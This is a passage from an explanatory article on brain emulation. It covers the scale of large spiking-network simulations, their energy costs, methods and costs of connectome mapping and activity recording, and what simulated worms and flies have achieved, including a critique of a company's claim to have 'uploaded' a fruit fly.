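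A program that draws the wiring at random can save most of the memory by not storing the synapses. It can keep the starting number of its random-number generator and recreate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron spikes. Feng and colleagues do this, and so did Izhikevich in an earlier simulation, because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store his synapses. This method works only for synapses that follow a statistical rule and never change. A random-number generator wouldn't reproduce a particular brain's wiring, and learning changes that wiring, so an emulation of a real brain would have to store its synapses individually.

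### The largest runs so far

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used most of the K computer, then one of the fastest machines in the world, to simulate 1.73 billion point neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team had wired the neurons at random and wanted to test the software, not to learn about the brain.

Later simulations have used more neurons or more detailed ones. Feng and colleagues give the sizes of the Fudan and Fugaku runs described below, as well as their own.

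| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 82,944 processors |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | detailed, with ion channels | 145,728 nodes |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point | 1,024 GPUs |
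| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | 18,432 nodes |

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai showed in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) that its software ran about ten times as fast on GPUs as NEST, a standard simulator, did on ordinary processors. Those tests used networks of a few million neurons with only about 100 synapses each. According to Asimov Press, the team's human-scale model ran 120 times slower than a brain and covered about five minutes of activity. To make the model fit on the hardware, the researchers gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells.

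Researchers using Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, simulated a mouse cortex in more detail. Their model has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, but each neuron has a shape and working ion channels, based on data from the Allen Institute. Each Fugaku node held about 60 neurons, while each of LineShine's much more powerful nodes held over 4 million. The mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops. At the same simulation speed and level of detail, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would require about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, says in the Allen Institute's announcement that it gives the team confidence that much larger models are achievable.

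Press reports have overstated what another machine has done. Early in 2026, the website Futurism reported on a team's plan to simulate a brain on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cerebral cortex.

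The team's paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), presents those numbers as an extrapolation. The largest network the team ran, on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, had the 230 million neurons shown in the table. To see whether bigger networks would fit, they had four processors build their share of a huge network without building the rest, and measured how much memory this took. From this they estimated that JUPITER could hold a network the size of the cortex. They are probably right about the memory, but no spikes travelled through the network in these tests, so the results provide little evidence of how fast such a network would run.

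LineShine has since passed that size in an actual run. The simulated synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think too little is known to model learning across the whole brain. The wiring between regions follows MRI scans, and the wiring within each small region is statistical. They plot 5,638 of the neurons under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings and describe the epileptic firing as more irregular. However, the plots compare two versions of the model with each other, not with recordings from a patient.

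In remarks that Tangermann quotes from New Scientist, Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, rightly distinguishes simulations the size of a brain, which he says we may be able to make, from simulations of the brain, which he says we can't. A network of 86 billion randomly wired neurons has no memories or skills, since nobody has measured the connections that would have to contain them. Running one is still useful because it shows that the number of neurons and synapses is no longer an obstacle in itself, at least for simple neurons.

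Speed also matters if a simulated brain is to learn. At the Fudan model's pace, one day of experience would take four months, and at the K computer's, more than six years. Small networks can already run much faster than real time. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, about 77,000 of them with 300 million synapses, at 22.7 times real speed. They used four Graphcore AI chips, in which every processing core has its own memory beside it. With eight chips, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times real speed.

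This approach would be difficult to scale up because memory inside a chip is scarce. At the same number of synapses per chip, simulating a human brain would require about 1.3 million chips.

### Twenty watts

Schöfmann and colleagues also measured how much energy their chips used. Simulating 15 minutes of activity took about 11,400 joules, or 12.6 joules per simulated second. A human brain uses about 20 joules per second but has more than a million times as many neurons as their network.

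The gap is easier to compare per synaptic event, meaning the delivery of one spike to one synapse. The chips used about 13 nanojoules for each event. If a brain's 10^14 synapses each receive one spike per second, simulating it in real time at that rate would take

10^14 × 13 × 10^−9 joules = 1.3 million joules per second

or 1.3 megawatts, about 65,000 times what the brain uses. This is probably too favourable to the computer. It leaves out the host machines and the cost of sending spikes between a vast number of chips, while the brain's 20 watts also pay for learning and for keeping its cells alive. Still, a large data centre could supply a few megawatts, or even a few tens of megawatts. On these figures a human-scale network of simple neurons would be expensive to run, but energy alone wouldn't prevent anyone from running it. A thousand compartments per neuron might.

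Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nervous tissue, are meant to close the gap. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many of them compute only when a spike arrives. A program that updates 10^14 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds makes 10^18 updates per second, but if each synapse receives one spike per second, only 10^14 of those updates involve a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues think this event-driven approach could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though by less in networks that fire often or use Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose state changes continuously. Software on ordinary chips can make some of the same savings. For example, Schöfmann and colleagues' program looks up a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

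Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel lists its maximum power as 2,600 watts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts, which is no better than the estimate for the Graphcore chips. Older designs can be considerably less energy-efficient. The British SpiNNaker system used about 600 nanojoules per synaptic event when simulating the same patch of cortex in 2019, although the two teams didn't measure exactly the same parts of their machines.

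These chips also restrict what a modeller can simulate. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit the precision of synaptic strengths, the length of delays and the behaviour of the neurons. BrainScaleS-2, a German system, uses analog circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's, so the system doesn't have to calculate those voltages in steps. But each chip has only 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that their small patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. If neurons turn out to depend on a process that a chip's designers left out, the modeller may have to wait for a new chip, whereas a programmable processor would need only a change to the code.

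## What would have to be measured in a brain before it could be simulated?

A supercomputer that can store 10^14 synaptic strengths is of little use for simulating a brain if the strengths are unknown. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, names the lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

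Modellers need data on a brain's wiring and its activity. To get both from the same animal, a team must record the activity while the animal is alive, then kill it and slice up its brain to map the wiring.

### Mapping the wiring

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (nm) wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nm. An ordinary light microscope can't separate things closer together than about 250 nm. Nearly all connectomes so far have therefore come from electron microscopes, by roughly these steps:

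1. Researchers fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then stain it with heavy metals so that the cell membranes show up.
2. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and take an image of each one.
3. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice.
4. People check the software's work and correct it, which is called proofreading.

The last step is slow because tiny error rates add up. An axon 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices of 20 nm. If the software lost track of an axon once every 50,000 slices on average, it would follow only 37 per cent of such axons correctly from end to end. Some errors split a neuron into pieces, while others merge two neurons, so that each appears to have the other's connections.

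John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The work took 15 years. They traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images, combining parts of several worms. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) still described the published diagrams as "neither accurate nor complete", and made a better one from White's material and new images. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Two worms of the same age can differ in up to 40 or 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, though mostly the same neurons touch one another.

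In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map took 33 person-years. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons.

In mammals, the largest densely mapped samples are each about one cubic millimetre. The mouse sample, from the visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses found by software, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons. The human sample came from a patient's temporal cortex during epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the team had proofread 104 of them when it released the data. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain.

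Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for how much of a human brain this is, 0.00007 per cent in their text and 0.000001 per cent in a table. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one of them is

1 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00008 per cent

The figure in the text is about right, and the one in the table is about 80 times too small.

### Making the brain bigger

Expansion microscopy lets researchers use light microscopes by enlarging the tissue first. They embed a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nm apart are 320 nm apart, which a light microscope can resolve. In 2025 a team used one such method, LICONN, to trace the neurons in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Imaging took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years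 for a whole mouse brain, but the team used a standard, fairly cheap instrument, and faster ones exist.

Expansion microscopy can also show the brain's chemistry, which electron microscopes barely capture, although they show the shapes of cells very well. Researchers can attach glowing labels to chosen proteins in the expanded tissue. In LICONN, these labels distinguished synapses that excite the receiving cell from those that inhibit it.

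The nonprofit E11 Bio has a way to make tracing errors less harmful. It uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 proteins, which acts as a barcode. If two pieces of axon have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as labelling everything in one colour. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. A mouse has about 270 neurons for each barcode, so software would also have to consider where the pieces are. Getting the proteins into every neuron is harder. One promising virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells.

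### What would a mouse connectome cost?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are bigger and have more complicated shapes, so the cost today would probably be higher.

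Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The charity said the project could take up to 17 years. By 2026, Schons was arguing in his essay for the same magazine that recent advances could make it possible in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google Research AI system that does much of the proofreading.

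The proofreading speed matters most. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, and a mouse brain has about 5 × 10^11. If that means an hour of a person's time with the software's help, the whole brain would take

5 × 10^11 ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the proofreading would cost $74 million. PATHFINDER's developers say it makes proofreading 84 times as productive. Without that improvement, the cost would be about $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range.

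Most of the drop in estimated cost, from billions of dollars to about a hundred million, depends on one result, which the developers obtained on high-quality images and reported in a preprint. Nobody has shown that it holds across a whole brain. Even if it does, only $26 million of the $100 million would be left for everything else, so imaging would have to become roughly ten times cheaper than Wellcome estimated. Barcodes might reduce the proofreading further, if they work at that scale. It now seems likely that a mouse connectome could be produced for well under Wellcome's estimate, but doing it for $100 million would require nearly everything to go right.

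*State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030, and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The trend is based on a worm, a fly and a fish, so it is an unreliable guide to mammals. At present speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, so storage is probably an easier problem than imaging.

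### Recording the activity

Dead brain tissue can be preserved, so a lab can spend years imaging it. To record brain activity, researchers have to detect events that last about a millisecond, across the whole brain at once, without harming the animal.

Calcium imaging covers more neurons than any other method. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it spikes, so the cell lights up under a microscope. But the glow fades slowly. With one common version of the protein, it takes about 150 milliseconds to fall by half, so spikes that come close together blur into one. With a newer version, it takes about 40 milliseconds. The microscope can be slower still, because it has to scan the brain layer by layer. A complete scan of a zebrafish larva's brain takes about a second.

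Voltage imaging uses a protein or dye that responds to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can show single spikes. The signal is much weaker, and the bright light needed to see it damages the cells, which usually limits a session to minutes. In 2023 a team used voltage imaging to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva, up to a third of its brain, at more than 200 scans per second.

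Electrodes measure electrical signals directly, with a timing precision well below a millisecond. A Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites, can record hundreds of neurons near its path, and a few probes together can record in the low thousands. Inserting enough probes to cover a whole brain would destroy it.

The table gives the position in September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

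| Animal | Wiring imaged in enough detail to see synapses | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | whole nervous system, in several individuals | about half, 1.7 times a second |
| Zebrafish larva | whole brain, proofreading unfinished | about 80 per cent of the brain, once a second |
| Fruit fly | whole brain and nerve cord | those in roughly the top third of the brain, about 10 times a second |
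| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent | up to 1 million, or 1.4 per cent, twice a second |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00008 per cent | about 100, for 10 to 20 minutes |

Nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. A worm bends as it crawls, which makes it hard to keep track of which neuron is which, and the largest study of freely moving worms recorded each worm for only 16 minutes. In the fly, the air-filled tubes that supply the brain with oxygen scatter the light used to image neurons. Most large recordings in the other animals also require clamping the head or embedding it in gel, so they show brain activity during only a small part of the animal's range of behaviour.

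Recording of neural activity will probably keep improving in small, transparent animals. But in a mouse, scattered light obscures single cells more than 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no method likely to reach every neuron. They think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. Anyone who wants to emulate a person would therefore have to infer much of what the neurons did in life from the brain's structure after death.

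### Is the wiring enough?

The worm is a good test case because its wiring is so well mapped. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used worms whose neurons can be switched on with light and glow when active. They switched on one neuron at a time and watched which others reacted. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, recording how strong each effect was, how fast it arrived and whether it excited or inhibited the second neuron.

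The signals didn't match what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Randi and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the measurements in mutant worms. Even many of the rapid effects between neurons depended on the packets in which cells store neuropeptides.

The worm may be an unusually hard case, because it relies heavily on this kind of signalling and few of its neurons spike. A fly model built from little more than the wiring has correctly predicted a number of responses, as the next section describes. But even a perfect wiring diagram leaves a lot out. An electron microscope doesn't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in the membrane, and researchers often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, because they are only about 2 nm across.

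### Different brains with the same activity

Adding recordings helps, but may not be enough. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder ran more than 20 million versions of a computer model of a small lobster circuit whose rhythm moves part of the stomach, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. Many versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm, so someone who had recorded only the rhythm couldn't have worked out which settings the lobster had.

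This can happen even with a single neuron. Take the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron again, with a steady input current I. The voltage it settles towards, if it doesn't spike first, is I divided by g, where g measures how easily charge leaks out (it is 1/R in the earlier equation). Compare two neurons, A and B, with B twice the size:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Input current | 0.2 nanoamps | 0.4 nanoamps |
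| Leak | 10 nanosiemens | 20 nanosiemens |
| Voltage it settles towards | 20 mV | 20 mV |
| The same, after a neuromodulator adds 5 nanosiemens of leak | 13.3 mV | 16 mV |

B also stores twice as much charge, so A and B have identical voltages at every instant before the neuromodulator arrives. With a threshold of 15 mV, both spike at the same times. Once the neuromodulator arrives, A falls silent and B keeps firing. A modeller who had used A's settings to match recordings of B would reproduce B's voltage exactly until then, but would wrongly predict that B falls silent too.

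An electron microscope would show that B is bigger, which would be enough here. But the microscope wouldn't help if two cells had the same size and shape and differed only in their mix of ion channels.

Recordings alone also can't show which neurons affect which, because the activity of two neurons that receive the same input will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. To find out, researchers have to interfere, for example by switching one neuron on with light, as Randi and colleagues did. They can then do the same to a model. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulated worm's responses with the real ones in this way.

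Interfering with every neuron quickly becomes impractical. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. In 2024 the neuroscientist Dean Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that only about 0.01 per cent of pairs have a direct synaptic connection. Measuring only those would leave about 2 million pairs. But this shortcut is reliable only if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the worm results cast doubt on that. If flies use neuropeptides as much as worms do, the shortcut would miss some of the effects that matter.

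### How far a few recordings can go

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how much a connectome determines about neural activity by using artificial networks, where they knew the right answer. One network stood in for the brain. They gave a second network the same connections, but not the first one's settings for individual neurons, and trained it to do the same task. It often learned the task with quite different internal activity. So in these networks, knowing the wiring and the task wasn't enough to determine what each neuron did.

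But when they also made the second network match recordings from a small subset of the neurons, it could predict the activity of the others. This is probably the most encouraging result in this area for anyone hoping to model a mouse, since only a small subset of its neurons can be recorded. It doesn't solve the problem for humans, because we can't record even a small subset spread across the human brain. Real neurons also differ from one another in more ways than the artificial ones did, so a real brain may require far more recordings.

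### The missing chemistry

Neuromodulators are the largest gap in the data, because they are missing from both the wiring maps and most recordings. Researchers have engineered proteins that glow when they bind a particular neuromodulator, much as the calcium sensors glow when they bind calcium. In 2025, tested sensors existed for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators. The mouse brain contains 500 to 850 peptides, and roughly half are classical neuropeptides.

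A modeller might not have to track them all. In the worm, researchers have identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor it activates. A map of which cells make each peptide and which carry its receptors would at least show which cells could affect one another. But the modeller would still have to find out how much of each peptide the cells release and when, how far it spreads, and what it does to the cells it reaches. Zanichelli and colleagues say that scientists don't yet understand how much neuropeptides contribute to the brain's overall processing.

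A simulation that learns would also need rules for how synapses change. A connectome shows one moment in an animal's life. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons' branches grow or retract over days or weeks, but researchers can't yet follow these changes reliably across a whole brain.

### The neuroscientists and the microchip

Some critics doubt that better data would help much. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a 1970s chip with a few thousand transistors, which engineers already understand completely. They used three old video games as the chip's "behaviour". Like neuroscientists studying brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time to see which games stopped working. They also recorded the transistors' activity and looked for patterns. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on gene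 activity that draws a lesson from the study, these methods didn't give them a satisfying explanation of how the chip worked.

This is a strong reason not to expect large datasets to explain the brain by themselves, but a much weaker argument against simulating one. Jonas and Kording did all this to a software copy of the chip, which other people had made by photographing the circuits and working out the connections. The copy ran the games, so a wiring diagram was enough to simulate this chip. The copy would have worked just as well if nobody had understood the processor's design.

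The copy worked because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, and the transistors in that chip all work in nearly the same way. Neurons vary far more, and nobody has a complete list of what each type does with its inputs. Understanding the brain might also be necessary for correcting errors in a simulation. If a simulated mouse behaved strangely, its makers would have to find which of billions of measurements was wrong, which would be very hard without some idea of how the brain was supposed to work.

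### Learning the rules in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to get the missing rules from animals small enough to measure almost completely. Researchers would record and interfere with a fish's or a fly's neurons, then map the wiring and the important proteins in the same animal. With enough of this data, software could learn to predict what a neuron does from how it looks and what it contains. Modellers could then apply those predictions to a mouse, where recordings cover only part of the brain, and eventually to a human.

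Researchers have already begun some of these measurements. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, then imaged the same fish's brain to map its wiring. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map to be ready in about a year. The team that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living animal's visual cortex. In 2023, researchers proposed working out how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

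The plan could fail if the rules don't carry over from one species to another. A rule that predicts how a worm's neuron responds may be of little use for predicting the response of a spiking neuron in a mouse's cortex. A zebrafish larva is closer to a mammal, but its brain is still growing when researchers study it and can change noticeably within hours.

The mouse cortex could be used to test whether function can be inferred from structure. Modellers could predict the neurons' activity from the anatomy alone, using rules from smaller animals, without seeing the recordings. If the predictions were close, the approach would look promising for larger brains. If they were poor, researchers could add protein maps or recordings from a few of the neurons and see how much each improved the predictions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a full emulation project for an animal with fewer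 than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and recommends answering questions like these before scaling up to mammals.

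## What have simulated nervous systems done so far?

Modellers have simulated worms, flies, fish and pieces of rodent cortex from incomplete measurements, filling the gaps by guessing or by adjusting the model until it behaved properly. To judge a model that crawls or sees like an animal, we need to know how much of its behaviour came from the animal's wiring and how much came from these guesses and adjustments.

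### The worm

OpenWorm, an international collaboration, has been trying to simulate the whole of *C. elegans* since 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes software made of modules that researchers can replace when they get better data. One module simulates the soft body and the fluid around it, and another simulates neurons. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the team joined the two. Simulated neurons first moved the simulated body in 2018, according to the project's own timeline, but OpenWorm still hasn't simulated the complete worm.

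BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma in Beijing published in December 2024, has fewer neurons but models each one in more detail. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, chosen because earlier studies had linked them to sensing or crawling. As the Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) explains, the team built in the cells' shapes, their ion channels and the connectome. The resulting network had the right structure, but the wiring alone didn't produce realistic activity, so the team optimised it. Connected to a virtual body, the network zigzagged towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do. This is an achievement, but the model covers only one kind of behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

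In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks using only recordings of the worm's neurons, not its wiring. The networks learned to predict the neurons' activity at the next moment from their activity so far, and the error fell steadily as the researchers added recordings. The networks are simulations in the strict sense, since nothing inside them corresponds to a particular synapse.

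Sceptics reasonably ask why a wiring diagram published in 1986 hasn't led to a working simulation of the worm. One reason is that the diagram showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether a given synapse excites or inhibits. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* dates a map of the signalling chemical at every synapse to 2024, but even that map doesn't establish which synapses excite and which inhibit, because a chemical's effect depends on the receptors of the cell that receives it. Most worm neurons also pass on smoothly varying voltages, so a modeller can't use a standard spiking model for all of them. Randi's team switched on one neuron at a time and found that many signals bypass the synapses.

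The recordings that could fill these gaps come from different worms. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding argue that these recordings also contain too little data to model the whole worm from the way its neurons affect one another. Both belong to a large group that wants to collect the missing data systematically (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*). A shortage of people may also be part of the explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any animal.

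Two 2025 preprints, summarised on The Transmitter's *C. elegans* page, found that the worm's map of synapses looks little like the map of which neurons influence which, but can still help predict the neurons' activity.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have got further with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated almost the whole brain with very few ingredients:

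1. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome and gave every one the same leaky integrate-and-fire model, with a resting voltage of −52 mV and a threshold of −45 mV.
2. They used software that infers each neuron's signalling chemical from the microscope images, and from this decided whether the neuron excites or inhibits the others.
3. They set the strength of each connection to the number of synapses in it, multiplied by 0.275 mV.
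4. That 0.275 is the only number they fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.
5. The model brain is silent until someone stimulates it. They made chosen sensory neurons spike at random at a set average rate, ran the model for one second, and counted which other neurons spiked. They did this 30 times for each experiment.

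If v is a neuron's voltage above rest and g is the input it has recently received, both in millivolts, the equations with time in milliseconds are

20 dv/dt = g − v and 5 dg/dt = −g

A spike arriving through n synapses adds 0.275n to g. Solving the equations shows that v rises for about 9 ms and peaks at about 0.16 times the amount added. A spike arriving through 100 synapses therefore raises the voltage by at most 4.3 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one such spike can't make the neuron fire, but two close together can.

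Shiu and colleagues compared the model with experiments on living flies. In many of the experiments, they used light to switch particular neurons on or off and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis.

| What the model had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| That ten known types of neuron respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| That activating each of these ten types extends the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
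| That five of them are needed for the response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| That six neurons are needed for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| That five other neurons aren't needed for the response to water | 4 of 5 |
| Which of 106 types of neuron lift the proboscis when activated | 101 of 106 |

The model was right in 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that could be checked, including some not in the table. That figure is high partly because only 14 of the 106 types in the large screen, shown in the last row, lifted the proboscis. Always answering no would have scored 87 per cent on that test. The model did much better than that. It predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis and was right about ten of them, but it missed four others. Without the large screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

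Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both points. Researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food. In a separate circuit, the model predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a neuron that triggers antenna cleaning, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Someone reading the wiring diagram would have expected the touch neurons to activate it, because they have 78 synapses directly onto it.

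The results depended mainly on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 with the correct strengths. Changing the fitted constant by 30 per cent in either direction lowered the accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent.

The model got a neuron called Usnea wrong, and a further experiment suggested that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. It also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a cell that is already silent has no effect. Its results depend on a guess that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, inhibits them. When the researchers assumed instead that glutamate excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. They trust only large differences between conditions, not the model's exact firing rates.

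### Adding a task

A wiring diagram doesn't show how each type of neuron behaves. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to infer this from the circuit's function. They built a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, wired like the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds. Without using any recordings of neurons, they adjusted these numbers by training the network on clips from an animated film until it could estimate how things in the picture were moving.

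Then they compared the model with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the ten best versions of the model correctly predicted which change a neuron type responds to for all 32 types where experiments had established it. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5, which are well known for this, respond to motion in one direction.

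Both the wiring and the task were necessary. The model still got the brightness preferences right when it had the wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, though it did poorly on the direction of motion. It did poorly on both when it was trained on the task with only a rough map of which types connect to which.

Even together, the connectome and the task didn't always determine how a neuron would respond. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network. In some, one type of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in others it preferred downward motion. The two groups' average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than half a per cent. In this case, a single recording from a living fly would rule out the wrong versions, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to combine a connectome with a few recordings.

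### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. It walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats, while neurons flicker on a display beside it. On 8 March Michael Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, said in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and called it a real uploaded animal. Millions of people saw the posts.

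Two days later the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which is much more modest. The fly combines existing models, and it works like this:

1. When the virtual body touches food or collects dust, software activates the matching taste or touch neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
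3. The software reads a handful of the model's output neurons. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed and another starts cleaning, while MN9 starts feeding. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body.
4. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle starts again.

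A real fly has over a thousand neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and a nerve cord that turns these commands into steps. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. The company calls the activity in its visual system somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The simulation also can't learn, and it largely lacks hunger and other internal states.

Andregg doesn't say where the 91 per cent comes from, and the technical account includes no such measurement of the virtual fly. The figure is probably Shiu and colleagues' score on their 164 predictions, since the numbers match and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. If so, it measures how well a brain model without a body predicted the effects of activating and silencing neurons, mostly in the feeding circuit, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

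The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the study of the fly's visual system, raised a more basic problem in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had already connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, walked realistically even though worms have no legs.

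The Transmitter reports that Eon also used this kind of training, but Eon describes hand-chosen links and ready-made controllers. The objection applies either way, because the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from the Janelia research campus in Virginia, describes how researchers there and at Google DeepMind had already made a virtual fly walk and fly without a connectome. They used a network trained on the movements of real flies.

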